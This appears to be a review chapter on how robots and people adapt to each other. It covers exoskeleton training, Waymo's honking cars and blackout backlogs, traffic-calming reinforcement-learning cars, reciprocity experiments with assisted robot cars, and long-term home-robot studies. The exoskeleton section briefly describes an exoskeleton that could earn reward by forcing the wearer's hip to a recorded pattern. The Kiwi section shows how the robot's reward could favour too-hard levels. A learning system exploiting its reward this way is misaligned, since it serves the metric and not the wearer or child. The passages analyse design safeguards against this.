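*Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026) reports that a physical robot's model could fit a person's recent movement well and still get the next movement wrong. Lowering one setting in the model cut the prediction error by about a fifth and the excess torque on the robot by 17 per cent. A designer who checks only how well the model fits the last second of movement could miss the errors that lead the robot to push against its partner.

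### Exoskeletons trained with a simulated wearer

An exoskeleton for healthy walkers should reduce their effort, so the goal is to shift work from the wearer to the device, which would count as failure in rehabilitation. But wearers change how they walk as soon as the device pushes, and this changes when it should push.

Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, trained a hip exoskeleton by reinforcement learning with a simulated wearer who had 26 muscles. They report that when both sides learn at once, the result can be oscillating torques, badly timed help or training that diverges. They therefore trained the pair in four stages:

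1. The simulated human learns to walk without the device.
2. The human adapts to the device's weight, with the motors off.
3. The human stops learning, and the exoskeleton learns when to push, with its torque limited to about a quarter of the maximum.
4. Both learn together at full torque.

The researchers also had to keep the exoskeleton from earning reward in unhelpful ways. In earlier stages, the simulated human earned reward for matching a recorded pattern of hip movement. An exoskeleton trained on the same reward could do well by holding the hip to that pattern, so the researchers removed this part of the reward in the third stage. Its replacement tended to drive the motors to their limits, so in the fourth stage they added penalties for large and abrupt torques.

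Eight healthy adults then walked in the physical exoskeleton, which ran the finished policy without further training. Wearing the 5.94-kilogram device with its motors off raised the energy they used to walk by 13.1 per cent. With the motors on, they used 19.7 per cent less energy than with them off, and 9.1 per cent less than with no exoskeleton. This is stronger evidence than the five-person test in *SMAT* (2026), an earlier report on the method, because energy use reflects effort across the whole body, and a device can relieve the hip muscles while making the wearer work harder elsewhere.

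In *UniExo* (2026), the joint stage of training reduced the power that the exoskeleton spent opposing the hip's movement by 65 to 81 per cent in simulations of walking, turning, walking backwards and running. The comparison used the same hip movements before and after this stage, so the gain came from changes in the device's pushes, some of which now arrived later in the stride. Six people also walked and jogged on a treadmill with the resulting controller. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) examines whether such training stays stable with a more detailed body and a range of body sizes and gaits.

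In Yuan and colleagues' tests, two programs had already adapted to each other, and the exoskeleton's policy no longer changed when a person put it on. The policy still responded to the wearer's movements at every moment, but only the wearer could still be learning, so the two could not have been learning from each other. The wearers' hips moved through a markedly larger range with the motors on, which the researchers describe as consistent with co-adaptation. However, a motor that pushes the thigh in the direction it is already going would probably widen the movement even if the wearer learned nothing.

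## How groups of robots and people produce effects no single robot shows

Unlike an exoskeleton, which responds to one wearer, a robotaxi shares the streets with many drivers and often with hundreds of other cars running the same software. Engineers can test each car thoroughly and still miss effects that appear only when several cars meet, or when they all need the same people at once.

### Cars that set off each other's horns

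In August 2024, honking from Waymo's driverless cars began waking people who lived next to a San Francisco car park where the cars waited between trips. A neighbour, Randol White, posted a video of more than two dozen cars there, some of them honking. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* reported that the noise peaked at about 4 a.m. When White spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, the honking had been going on at all hours for two weeks.

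Waymo said the noise came from a new feature that makes a car honk when another car reverses too close to it. On the street, this warns a driver who hasn't looked. If one car in a hundred has the feature, a driver who backs up too far will set off a horn about once in a hundred times, but in a car park full of Waymo cars it will happen every time. The company said that the feature had worked well in the city, but that it had not expected so much honking in its own car parks.

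None of this required learning or any memory of earlier nights. Each car only had to detect where the others were at that moment. Headlines described the cars as honking at each other, but the trigger was a reversing car, so one honk probably didn't provoke the next. Still, a car parked alone would not have honked, and nobody had designed the cars to honk as a group every night.

Neighbours would soon complain to a human driver who kept honking at 4 a.m. White pointed out that there was nobody in the car park to talk to, and Waymo had not answered his message when he spoke to the newspaper. The neighbours could change the cars' behaviour only through the company, which eventually updated the software.

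### A queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers cross in turn, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its decision first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got past more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

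Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller outages. A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have shown only a brief pause and a sensible decision. The trouble arose because so many cars needed an answer at the same time.

In an invented example, helpers can clear 600 requests an hour, but 900 arrive. After one hour, 300 requests are waiting, so if the helpers take them in order, a new request will wait 30 minutes.

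Waiting cars can also create more requests, because a car stuck behind one may ask for help too. Suppose each waiting car causes one extra request an hour. The table compares the two cases.

| Time since the outage began | No extra requests: number waiting, wait for a new request | With extra requests: number waiting, wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 150, 15 minutes | 195, 19 minutes |
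| 1 hour | 300, 30 minutes | 515, 52 minutes |
| 2 hours | 600, 1 hour | 1,917, 3 hours 12 minutes |

The extra requests can also keep the jam going after its cause is gone. Suppose the power comes back after an hour and ordinary requests drop to 100 an hour. If waiting cars cause no extra requests, the helpers clear the backlog in 36 minutes. If waiting cars do cause extra requests, the 515 cars waiting by then add 515 requests an hour. The total of 615 an hour is more than the helpers can clear, so the queue keeps growing even though the traffic lights are working again. In reality, it would eventually stop growing because the fleet has a limited number of cars.

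An operator can break the loop by taking cars off the road or by having them send fewer requests. During the outage, Waymo took cars off the road: it paused its service, directed cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. In the example, cutting requests by a third, to 600 an hour, would prevent the backlog. Waymo chose to reduce requests in future outages, with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The drawback is that people will check fewer of the cars' decisions.

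The real figures for stalled robotaxis are mostly unknown. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a conference in January at which Waymo largely repeated its earlier account to California's regulator. In March, after a City Hall hearing, The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages, though the same car may have stopped more than once.

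A second queue formed among the people trying to get the cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that a city supervisor at the same hearing described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo had told the regulator that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

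### Other explanations for the outage jams

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". This is consistent with Waymo's account, in which each car followed its instructions but the company had too little capacity to answer every car.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered several further explanations, which he labelled as speculation:

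- **Lost connections.** If the outage had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cellular networks did go down, but this doesn't show that Waymo's cars lost contact. Waymo described late answers, which suggests that at least some cars could still communicate.
- **Rejected advice.** The remote workers may have been able to reach the cars, but the cars' software may have judged everything they recommended to be unacceptable.
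- **Poor handling of the queue.** A bad system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others, which he had experienced himself. When this happens, the order in which a helper answers the cars' requests matters. Suppose three cars are stuck in a line and the one at the back sent the first request. A helper who takes requests in order will tell that car to go while it is still blocked. The helper needs to free the front car first, but can't know this from a system that treats every car as a separate case.

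Cars can also get trapped in a jam they did not start. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, traffic, crowds and road closures held up about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Some sat until their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove several. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that the cars also blocked traffic. A car with a flat battery remains an obstacle after the road ahead clears, so the jam can prolong itself, much as in the queue example.

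Such situations may become more common as fleets grow. By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### A hundred cars that stopped for the same reason

Many robots can fail at the same time without it being a group effect. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some in fast traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that police blamed a "system malfunction" without giving details. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

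A hundred days later, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave a more specific cause. It said the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule telling them to stop where they were, but it named no source. If the article is right, a Baidu car would have stopped that evening even if it had been the only one in the city, so the stoppage was not emergent. In San Francisco, by contrast, a single car that sent a query about a dark traffic light would probably have got an answer quickly.

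The two failures also need different remedies. More helpers would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but would not have helped cars that nobody could reach. A Chinese national standard drafted in June 2026 requires a self-driving system to handle lost communication or failed remote assistance by itself. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that in July China was again permitting robotaxis after suspending them for several months.

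### How one car can calm a traffic jam

Traffic can jam even when nothing has broken down and nothing is blocking the road. In one experiment, 22 people drove round a circular track 230 metres long, and waves of stop-and-go traffic formed and travelled backwards through the line of cars.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each driver slows down by 10 per cent more than the driver in front did. If one of the 22 drivers slows by 1 kilometre an hour, the disturbance grows to about 8 kilometres an hour after one lap. If a robot car replaces one driver and slows by only a tenth as much as the car in front, the disturbance shrinks to 0.74 kilometres an hour after a lap and eventually dies out. One robot car is enough because every disturbance has to pass through it.

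In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) found that a simulated car could learn to do this by reinforcement learning. The car's only inputs were its own speed, its distance from the car in front and the difference between their speeds. Its reward rose with the average speed of all 22 cars and fell the more it accelerated and braked.

The other 21 drivers were also simulated. They followed a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model:

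acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (H/h)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is their preferred speed on an empty road, and a is their maximum acceleration. The gap to the car in front is h, and the gap the driver wants is H. With the settings Wu and colleagues used, H is 2 metres plus the distance covered in one second, plus an extra margin if the driver is closing on the car ahead. The researchers also added small random variations to the drivers' acceleration.

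When 22 cars are spaced evenly on a 260-metre track, the gaps between them are about 6.8 metres, so they can all travel at about 4.8 metres a second. But this steady flow is unstable, and stop-and-go waves appeared when all the cars followed the formula. With one learning car, the traffic settled close to the ideal speed, and its policy also worked at traffic densities outside those it had trained on. Two hand-written controllers also calmed the traffic, but at lower speeds.

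The learning cars were rewarded for smoother traffic, so that result counts as designed, but other behaviour in the same study was less directly specified. When several learning cars drove one behind another, they learned to leave smaller gaps than the simulated humans did, which let all the vehicles go faster. On a two-lane track, six learning cars that started together in the outer lane ended up with three in each lane. However, a single policy controlled all six using information about every vehicle, so this was closer to a central plan than to an arrangement between separate robots.

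Wu and colleagues cite a field test in which one automated car, running a hand-written controller among human drivers on a circular track, reduced fuel use by 40 per cent. In their own simulations, the other drivers did not learn about the robot car and could not overtake it on the single lane. They point out that their best policies leave large gaps in the traffic, which would encourage other drivers to change lanes on a wider road. Since people exploit cautious cars, the calming effect might weaken as drivers learned to fill those gaps.

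### Selfish cars that make room

Wu and colleagues rewarded their robot for helping everyone. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) asked whether traffic would still improve if every robot car acted only in its own interest. They simulated a 1,000-metre, three-lane ring road at four traffic densities, with robot cars making up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the traffic. Each robot car learned when to change lanes, and its only reward was its own speed, minus a penalty for each lane change.

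Human drivers again followed fixed formulas, one for keeping their distance and one for changing lanes. They stayed at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle. Robot cars stayed 1.25 seconds behind a human driver but only 1 second behind another robot car, on the assumption that robot cars could communicate with each other.

These distances explain why the cars' order matters. Suppose four robot cars and four human drivers share a looped lane. If they alternate, every robot car follows a human and every human follows a robot car, so the gaps add up to 4 × 1.25 + 4 × 1.5 = 11 seconds. If the four robot cars travel together, three of them follow another robot car, and the total falls to 3 × 1 + 1.25 + 4 × 1.5 = 10.25 seconds. The lane can then carry about 7 per cent more traffic. Joining other robot cars can therefore help a robot car go faster, and the space this frees can benefit the human drivers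 too.

Chen and colleagues call this kind of outcome collective rationality, meaning that drivers who pursue their own interests reach an arrangement that leaves neither group worse off. They propose that it arises because vehicles of the same type group together, and they report that the simulations support this. At its busiest, the road also carried more traffic than when the robot cars used the simulator's ordinary lane-changing rules.

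The benefits were not uniform, however. Chen and colleagues counted a group as no worse off if its average speed fell by less than a set tolerance. Human drivers met this test in all 12 combinations of density and traffic mix with a tolerance of 1 per cent, but including the robot cars required a tolerance of 4 per cent. Learning to pursue speed therefore made the robot cars slightly slower in some cases. The researchers attribute these losses to variation introduced by the learned policy and consider them acceptable.

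In the theoretical model that Chen and colleagues fitted to the results, human drivers received about 65 per cent of the benefit. They suggest that passengers in robot cars already gain leisure time and other advantages, so there is less reason for those cars to go faster. That can't explain the simulation, because the robot cars' reward did not include passengers' leisure.

More fundamentally, the gain depends on the following distances, which Chen and colleagues assumed because there was little data on real robot cars. If robot cars kept the same distance behind every vehicle, grouping them would free no space. All the robot cars also shared one neural network, as if one company had built them, so the study does not show what would happen if competing companies trained their cars separately. Chen and colleagues' cars could form groups through their own lane changes, whereas those in the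 earlier study of road capacity by Lazar and colleagues had to influence human drivers to do so.

### When a safety feature changes how people treat each other

Human drivers also have customs that these formulas leave out, such as taking turns to give way on a narrow road. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested whether simple driving assistance changes such customs. They recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person steered a physical robot car, about 6.5 centimetres long, using the view from its camera.

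The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each had to reach the other end. Each driver's bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank to nothing over 30 seconds. A car that left the road to let the other pass moved 75 per cent slower while off it. If the cars crashed, both drivers got nothing. Each pair played ten rounds, which took about 18 minutes with the instructions and a survey.

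This is another version of the game of chicken. Suppose an unobstructed run is worth 10 points and swerving costs 4.

| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 | 10 |
| You swerve | 6 | 6 |

If both drivers always swerve, they get 6 each. If they take turns, each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, for an average of 8. To start this pattern, one of them has to give way without knowing whether the other will do so in the next round.

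Some of the cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once when they came close to an obstacle. The drivers then had to decide who would move. Other cars had automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver had not. Automatic steering changes the 0 for a head-on crash in the table to about 6, so going straight is never worse than swerving, whatever the other driver does.

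A third version of the cars had both features. Half the pairs in each group could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" These are the results as percentages of rounds:

| | One driver gave way (no messages) | Drivers took turns (no messages) | Drivers took turns (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
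| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking made people significantly more likely to give way, probably because it gave them time to see what the other driver was doing. It also increased turn-taking, but not significantly. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any round. People drove faster, and in at least 96 per cent of cases they had not swerved by the time the collision warning came on. They sent a message only 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for drivers without assistance, and often passed each other before the message could arrive.

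The robot cars' fixed safety rule changed what each driver could expect from the other, and the custom of taking turns never developed. The cars did not learn, and no one programmed them to make people selfish.

### Was it only the incentives?

With automatic steering, people may have made a sensible choice in a game that no longer rewarded giving way. The version with both automatic braking and steering tests this explanation, because Shirado and colleagues made its automatic swerve take longer than swerving by hand, so that taking turns would again be the best strategy. People gave way about as often as with braking alone, but even with messages they took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.7 per cent without assistance. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people who know the car will prevent a crash stop seeing the road as a problem they share with the other driver.

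Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned more despite the loss of turn-taking, averaging 65.4 cents a round compared with 55.8 cents for those without assistance. They crashed less and lost little time by swerving late. They also earned more than the pairs who successfully took turns without assistance. But people were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver had given way to them, regardless of how much they earned. Whether automatic steering made things worse therefore depends on how much one values courtesy between drivers.

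The effect of automatic steering on how people drive matters more if it persists without the assistance. In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs had automatic steering for the first five rounds and then lost it, while another 15 pairs gained it halfway through. The researchers told everyone about the change. Drivers who gained automatic steering soon stopped giving way. Those who lost it did not significantly change how often they gave way, how they drove or how much they communicated, even though the car would no longer prevent a crash.

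This resembles the way people carried habits from the table-carrying task into the corridor game. However, the drivers had only five rounds to readjust, and an experiment with 15 pairs could have missed a modest recovery. The experiment shows that the effect can outlast the assistance by a few minutes, but nobody knows whether it would last a week.

### The follow-up with virtual cars

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones that looked and moved in much the same way. The 120 pairs of participants all knew whether their cars were real. With automatic steering, people again never took turns, whether the cars were physical or virtual, and with or without messages.

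| Without automatic steering | Took turns | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars, no messages | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Virtual cars, with messages | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Physical cars, no messages | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| Physical cars, with messages | 24.7% | 10.7% |

People crashed physical cars less often than virtual ones, and messages encouraged turn-taking much more when the cars were physical. People behaved differently just because they believed the cars existed, so simulated studies of human-robot teams may not show how people behave with real robots. The results for physical cars are nearly identical to those from 2023, and the researchers had registered a plan for the physical experiment in 2022, so the two studies may share some sessions. The results for virtual cars are the clearest new evidence that automatic steering suppresses turn-taking.

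The drivers' comments also differed. One person with automatic steering "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Several people who steered for themselves referred to themselves and their partner as "we", and one said they had treated the game like real life because they were courteous in real life.

Real roads differ from this game in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. In the game, nobody could get hurt, and drivers met the same partner ten times in a row. On a busy road, people usually meet strangers, so giving way depends more on a general expectation that others will do the same. Both partners also had the same assistance and knew it, whereas real drivers often can't tell what another car will do by itself. Every round was a potential head-on collision, so drivers could rely on automatic steering all the time. On most real journeys, an emergency system never intervenes,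 so drivers may have little chance to learn to depend on it.

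## What weeks and months of real use have shown

The drivers who lost automatic steering had only five rounds, lasting minutes, to get back into the habit of giving way. Researchers have to bring the same people back to the same robot to find out which habits last for weeks. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 120 long-term studies conducted between 2003 and 2023. But it counts a study as long-term if the same people had more than three sessions across three consecutive days, so some of these studies may have ended within a week.

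Few long studies have used a robot that learns. Most of the learning robots described so far spent less than a day with each person, while several longer studies used robots that learned little or nothing. In earlier work on socially assistive robots, which help people by coaching or talking to them, a hidden person often controlled the robot. In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, Maure and Bruno describe a shift towards robots that run by themselves, and Matheus and colleagues found a similar trend. But a robot can run by itself for months without learning anything. Companies train robots on data from deployed fleets, but the studies of this measured how well the robots did their tasks, not how the people around them changed.

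### The novelty effect

People pay attention to a new robot partly because it is new. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a study of a robot barista, describes this novelty effect as an initial excitement that fades. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) points out that people may also achieve more at first because the technology interests them, without any real improvement.

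As a robot's novelty fades, the drop in use can hide what the robot has learned. In an invented example, people at first use a home robot twice a day because it is useful and another eight times because it is new, and the uses due to novelty halve every week. A second robot is the same except that it learns, so each week people use it for one more useful task a day.

| Week | Uses per day, robot that never changes | Uses per day, robot that learns |
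|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

People use the learning robot 40 per cent less by the third week, although it has been improving throughout. A researcher who studied only that robot might conclude that it was adapting badly. Comparing it with the unchanging robot shows the improvement, because both lose their novelty at the same rate.

The opposite mistake is to credit the robot with an improvement that came from people's enthusiasm. If children try especially hard in their first lessons with a robot tutor while it is adjusting its teaching, their good scores may look like a result of the adjustments. A later update can cause the same confusion. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a three-week study of a navigation robot for blind people, notes that novelty effects are strongest just after a technology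 is introduced or modified.

Several studies have found that people lose interest in robots over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) cites one in which children responded less and less to robot tutors, and another in which children grew bored with the robots in their schools. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* cites similar results for Pleo, a toy dinosaur that did not live up to people's expectations, and for QRIO, a small humanoid. But towards the end of the QRIO study, children were hugging the robot and pulling its hand to ask it to go for a walk. The researchers would have missed this if they had stopped when interest was low.

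Sometimes people lose interest because they have learned what the robot will do. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant felt better prepared as the sessions went on but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable. The participant had adapted to the robot by becoming less involved.

### A home tutor that learned slowly

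*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning robot that spent an average of 41 days in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. The robot, Kiwi, sat on a table and played a space explorer who needed the child's help to get home. Children helped by playing simple maths games on a touchscreen, such as dragging the right number of moon rocks into a box. Kiwi worked without an operator, and families switched it on when they liked.

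Kiwi used Q-learning, as the rock-clearing robot did, to choose one of five difficulty levels for each of ten games. It also learned which of four kinds of hint to give. The first two children had an early version for which there are no data on this learning. For the others, the reward for choosing difficulty level c was

+c if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and −c if they made more

Kiwi's choice of difficulty began to settle only after more than 100 games. Ten games with five levels each make 50 combinations, so trying each one just twice takes 100 games. At about 13 games a session, a child would need about ten sessions to get that far, and the children averaged only 14 sessions. Kiwi was therefore still learning the right difficulty during most of a typical child's time with it. It took less time to learn which hints to give, needing only 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help.

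The researchers had enough good video to measure the engagement of seven children. On average, these children were engaged 65 per cent of the time, with no significant change over the month. The novelty effect therefore did not show up even in the home, where it might have been most expected because children were free to ignore the robot. However, the researchers had encouraged the children to do five sessions a week.

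Children for whom Kiwi settled on a low difficulty were less engaged than the others. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children had to sit through many games that were too hard while Kiwi was still learning. The reward formula could make this worse. If a child has a probability p of staying within the mistake limit, the expected reward is

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

A child who always succeeds at level 1 earns Kiwi an average reward of 1. If the same child succeeds in seven out of ten games at level 5, the hardest level, the average reward is 2, so Kiwi would favour that level. This follows from the formula; the researchers did not observe it. Another possibility is that children who find maths difficult lose interest in maths games more easily, whatever the robot does.

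All 16 children who took the final tests improved, by an average of about seven points in each of two areas of maths. But they were also in full-time education, and the study had no comparison group, which Clabaugh and colleagues say is common in autism research because children's needs vary so much. Children improved even when Kiwi had not settled on a difficulty level for them. The study shows that a robot can keep learning in a family home for a month, but not how much that learning helped the children.

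### Working around a slow robot

People can also develop new routines with a robot that does not learn. In *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction Using Task- and Scenario-Based Prototyping* (2015), Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues invited 12 people to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary house fitted with sensors. The participants visited for about an hour a week over eight weeks and worked with Sunflower, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and a tray.

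In one task, people had to move 100 plastic balls from the kitchen to the living room using only one hand. They could put some of the balls on the tray of the robot, Sunflower, and send it to the other room, but the robot was slow. When they first did this, in week 2, they tended to walk alongside the robot or wait for it at each end. By week 5, some had stopped waiting and made their own trips, loading or unloading the robot when they happened to be in the same room. This was more common in week 8.

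On average, people felt less rushed working with the robot in week 8 than in week 2. Their average score for time pressure fell from 6.1 to 1.7 with the robot and rose from 1.4 to 2.0 without it. The week 2 scores varied widely, and the evidence that the robot's effect changed over time was borderline (p = .05), but people's own accounts support it.

The researchers call this "mutual adaptation", although the robot only carried out touchscreen commands and the people did the adapting. The new routine is still an emergent behaviour of the team, because nobody specified it and it depended on how people responded to the robot. People would have had less reason to stop waiting if the robot had been faster. Some also admitted to making less effort when the robot was helping, much like the patients who let a rehabilitation robot lift their arms.

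In another task, people had to put Scrabble tiles into the correct compartments of a medicine dispenser in the living room, using a list that had to stay in the kitchen. Sunflower was supposed to serve as a memory aid by showing a quarter of the list at a time on its screen. When people worked without the robot, most gradually adopted a better method. They arranged the tiles in the palm of one hand in the same pattern as the compartments, then carried them over. By week 5, two people were using the robot as a trolley instead of a memory aid, laying out the tiles on its tray in this pattern and sending it to the living room.

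People still found the task less mentally demanding with the robot's help, but some came to feel that it interfered with their own method. They also tended to find the task more frustrating with the robot, though this difference was not significant (p = .10). A robot that gives the same help every week can therefore become less useful as its partner gets better at the job.

Longer studies of mobile robots in homes have found that people's views of the robots change. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* describes a six-month study of Roomba vacuum cleaners in 30 households. People began to view the robots as social agents after first using them, and were more satisfied with them while adopting them into their lives.

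### What people continued to expect

Syrdal (2018), in *The Impact of Social Expectations towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, asked nine people whether they wanted a robot to be more like an equal, a pet or something they controlled. The participants then had nine sessions with robots in the Robot House, two a week, though one left after the sixth.

Their preferences barely changed. On a five-point scale, the average preference for a robot that was like an equal was 3.9 before the first session and 3.8 after the last. They rated the robots they had used lower, at 3.1. This gap is weak evidence that the robots fell short, because there were so few participants and it varied a lot between them. The stable preferences are more informative, since they suggest that people did not simply learn to want whatever the robot offered. In both this study and the earlier one with 12 people, participants'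 initial expectations were related to how they judged the robots weeks later.

People rated the robots' usability above the usual benchmark of about 70 out of 100 only in the first session. This could be the novelty effect, but the ratings did not differ significantly between sessions, so it could also be chance.

### Trust in a robot that forgets

A learning robot can lose people's trust by forgetting what they have taught it. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) tested this with 60 students. Each student had five laboratory sessions of 20 to 30 minutes with a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. The first and last sessions were 25 days apart on average. In each session, the student taught the robot the names of five household objects by showing them to its camera, then named objects for it to point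 to.

The robot used one of three learning methods, and 20 people worked with each:

- **Fine-tuning.** The robot trained its neural network only on the new objects, which tends to overwrite what it learned before.
- **Centroid-based concept learning (CBCL).** The robot stored a compact description of each object and left the older descriptions alone.
- **Joint training.** The robot kept all its earlier images and trained on everything again in each session.

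With fine-tuning, the share of objects the robot found correctly fell from about 50 per cent in the first session to about 25 per cent in the last three, and people's trust in it fell from 2.5 to 1.5 on a five-point scale. With CBCL, the share stayed at around 50 per cent, and trust was significantly lower than at the start in only one later session. With joint training, the share fell from about 60 to 45 per cent, but trust did not change significantly.

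Trust therefore seems to have depended more on whether the robot got worse than on how often people met it. But the students did not trust any version very much. The low trust surprised Ayub and colleagues only for joint training, which in theory should not forget anything. CBCL and joint training had been over 90 per cent accurate on prepared data or when experimenters taught the robot, but ordinary users showed it only about five images of each object and chose their own names and camera angles.

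Long tests can mislead when the researchers act as the users. *Interactive Continual Learning Architecture for Long-Term Personalization of Home Service Robots* (2024) reports that a mobile robot adapted to changes in its surroundings and fetched objects during two months of testing. But the tests took place in a laboratory with the experimenters as users, and they may have taught the robot better than a family would.

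In later sessions, many students with the forgetful version of the robot began asking it mostly about new objects. For these students, it scored about as well as CBCL because they were no longer asking about the things it had forgotten. Some students also called every cup and mug "cup", which gave the robot fresh examples of a word it would otherwise have forgotten.

As with the invented kitchen robot whose operator stopped giving it glass cups, this robot's success rate depends partly on which tasks people still give it. Ayub and colleagues let people choose what to test, and they do not establish why so many favoured new objects. People may have been avoiding the robot's weakness or just been more interested in what they had taught it that day.

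### Early mistakes and emotional trust

The timing of a robot's mistakes may also matter. In *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, by Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, six participants visited the Robot House twice a week for three weeks. The robot, Care-O-bot 4, made two serious errors on either the first or the last day. It told a visitor the participant's personal information, and it appeared to have left the gas on. At the end of the study, the researchers staged a fire alarm and asked the participants who should deal with it.

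Of the three people who saw the errors on the last day, two trusted the robot to handle the fire, and the third wanted to deal with it together with the robot. None of the three who saw the errors on the first day trusted the robot to handle it, even though it had behaved well since then. Rossi and colleagues suggest that first impressions shaped people's trust. This is intriguing because the people who trusted the robot most had seen its errors most recently. But if two of the six would have trusted the robot regardless of when they saw the errors, chance alone would put both in the same group two times in five.

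Trust also has more than one component. *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots* distinguishes cognitive trust, roughly confidence in a robot's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which is more emotional. Over repeated conversations with a social robot, cognitive trust stayed about the same while affective trust gradually rose. Someone might therefore grow fond of a robot over several weeks without becoming more willing to rely on it. Ayub and colleagues' trust questionnaire covered only cognitive trust.

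### Robots that remember their users

A robot built on a large language model can hold a fairly open conversation without further training, and it can store notes about each user for next time. This makes personalisation easier to build, but *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes the difficulty of keeping a reliable record of a person whose needs keep changing. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of 86 articles on robots with language models, reports that few studies had systematically examined what such robots mean for their users.

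In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory in public. They installed a coffee-making robot arm in a university building and analysed 12 days of use over three weeks, during which 108 customers placed 148 orders. The robot used two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, to interpret what people said and to talk to them. After each conversation, it wrote a short summary and filed it under the email address the customer had typed when ordering, so it could greet returning customers as people it had met before. It kept its memory of customers in these summaries rather than in changes to the models' weights.

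The robot often failed to remember returning customers because they did not type the same email address every time. Fifteen customers made 40 return visits between them, and the robot recognised them on only 16. Once, it mistook a customer for someone else. The most frequent customer came on 12 days and typed different gibberish for their name and email each time, so the robot never recognised them.

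The robot ignored its regular customers, though nobody had designed it to, because its memory relied on email addresses and customers had no strong reason to give real ones. Those who typed nonsense may have wanted to get through the form quickly or protect their privacy. Recognising faces would have avoided the problem, but Pineda and colleagues had decided against storing facial features in a public place because of concerns about consent and data storage.

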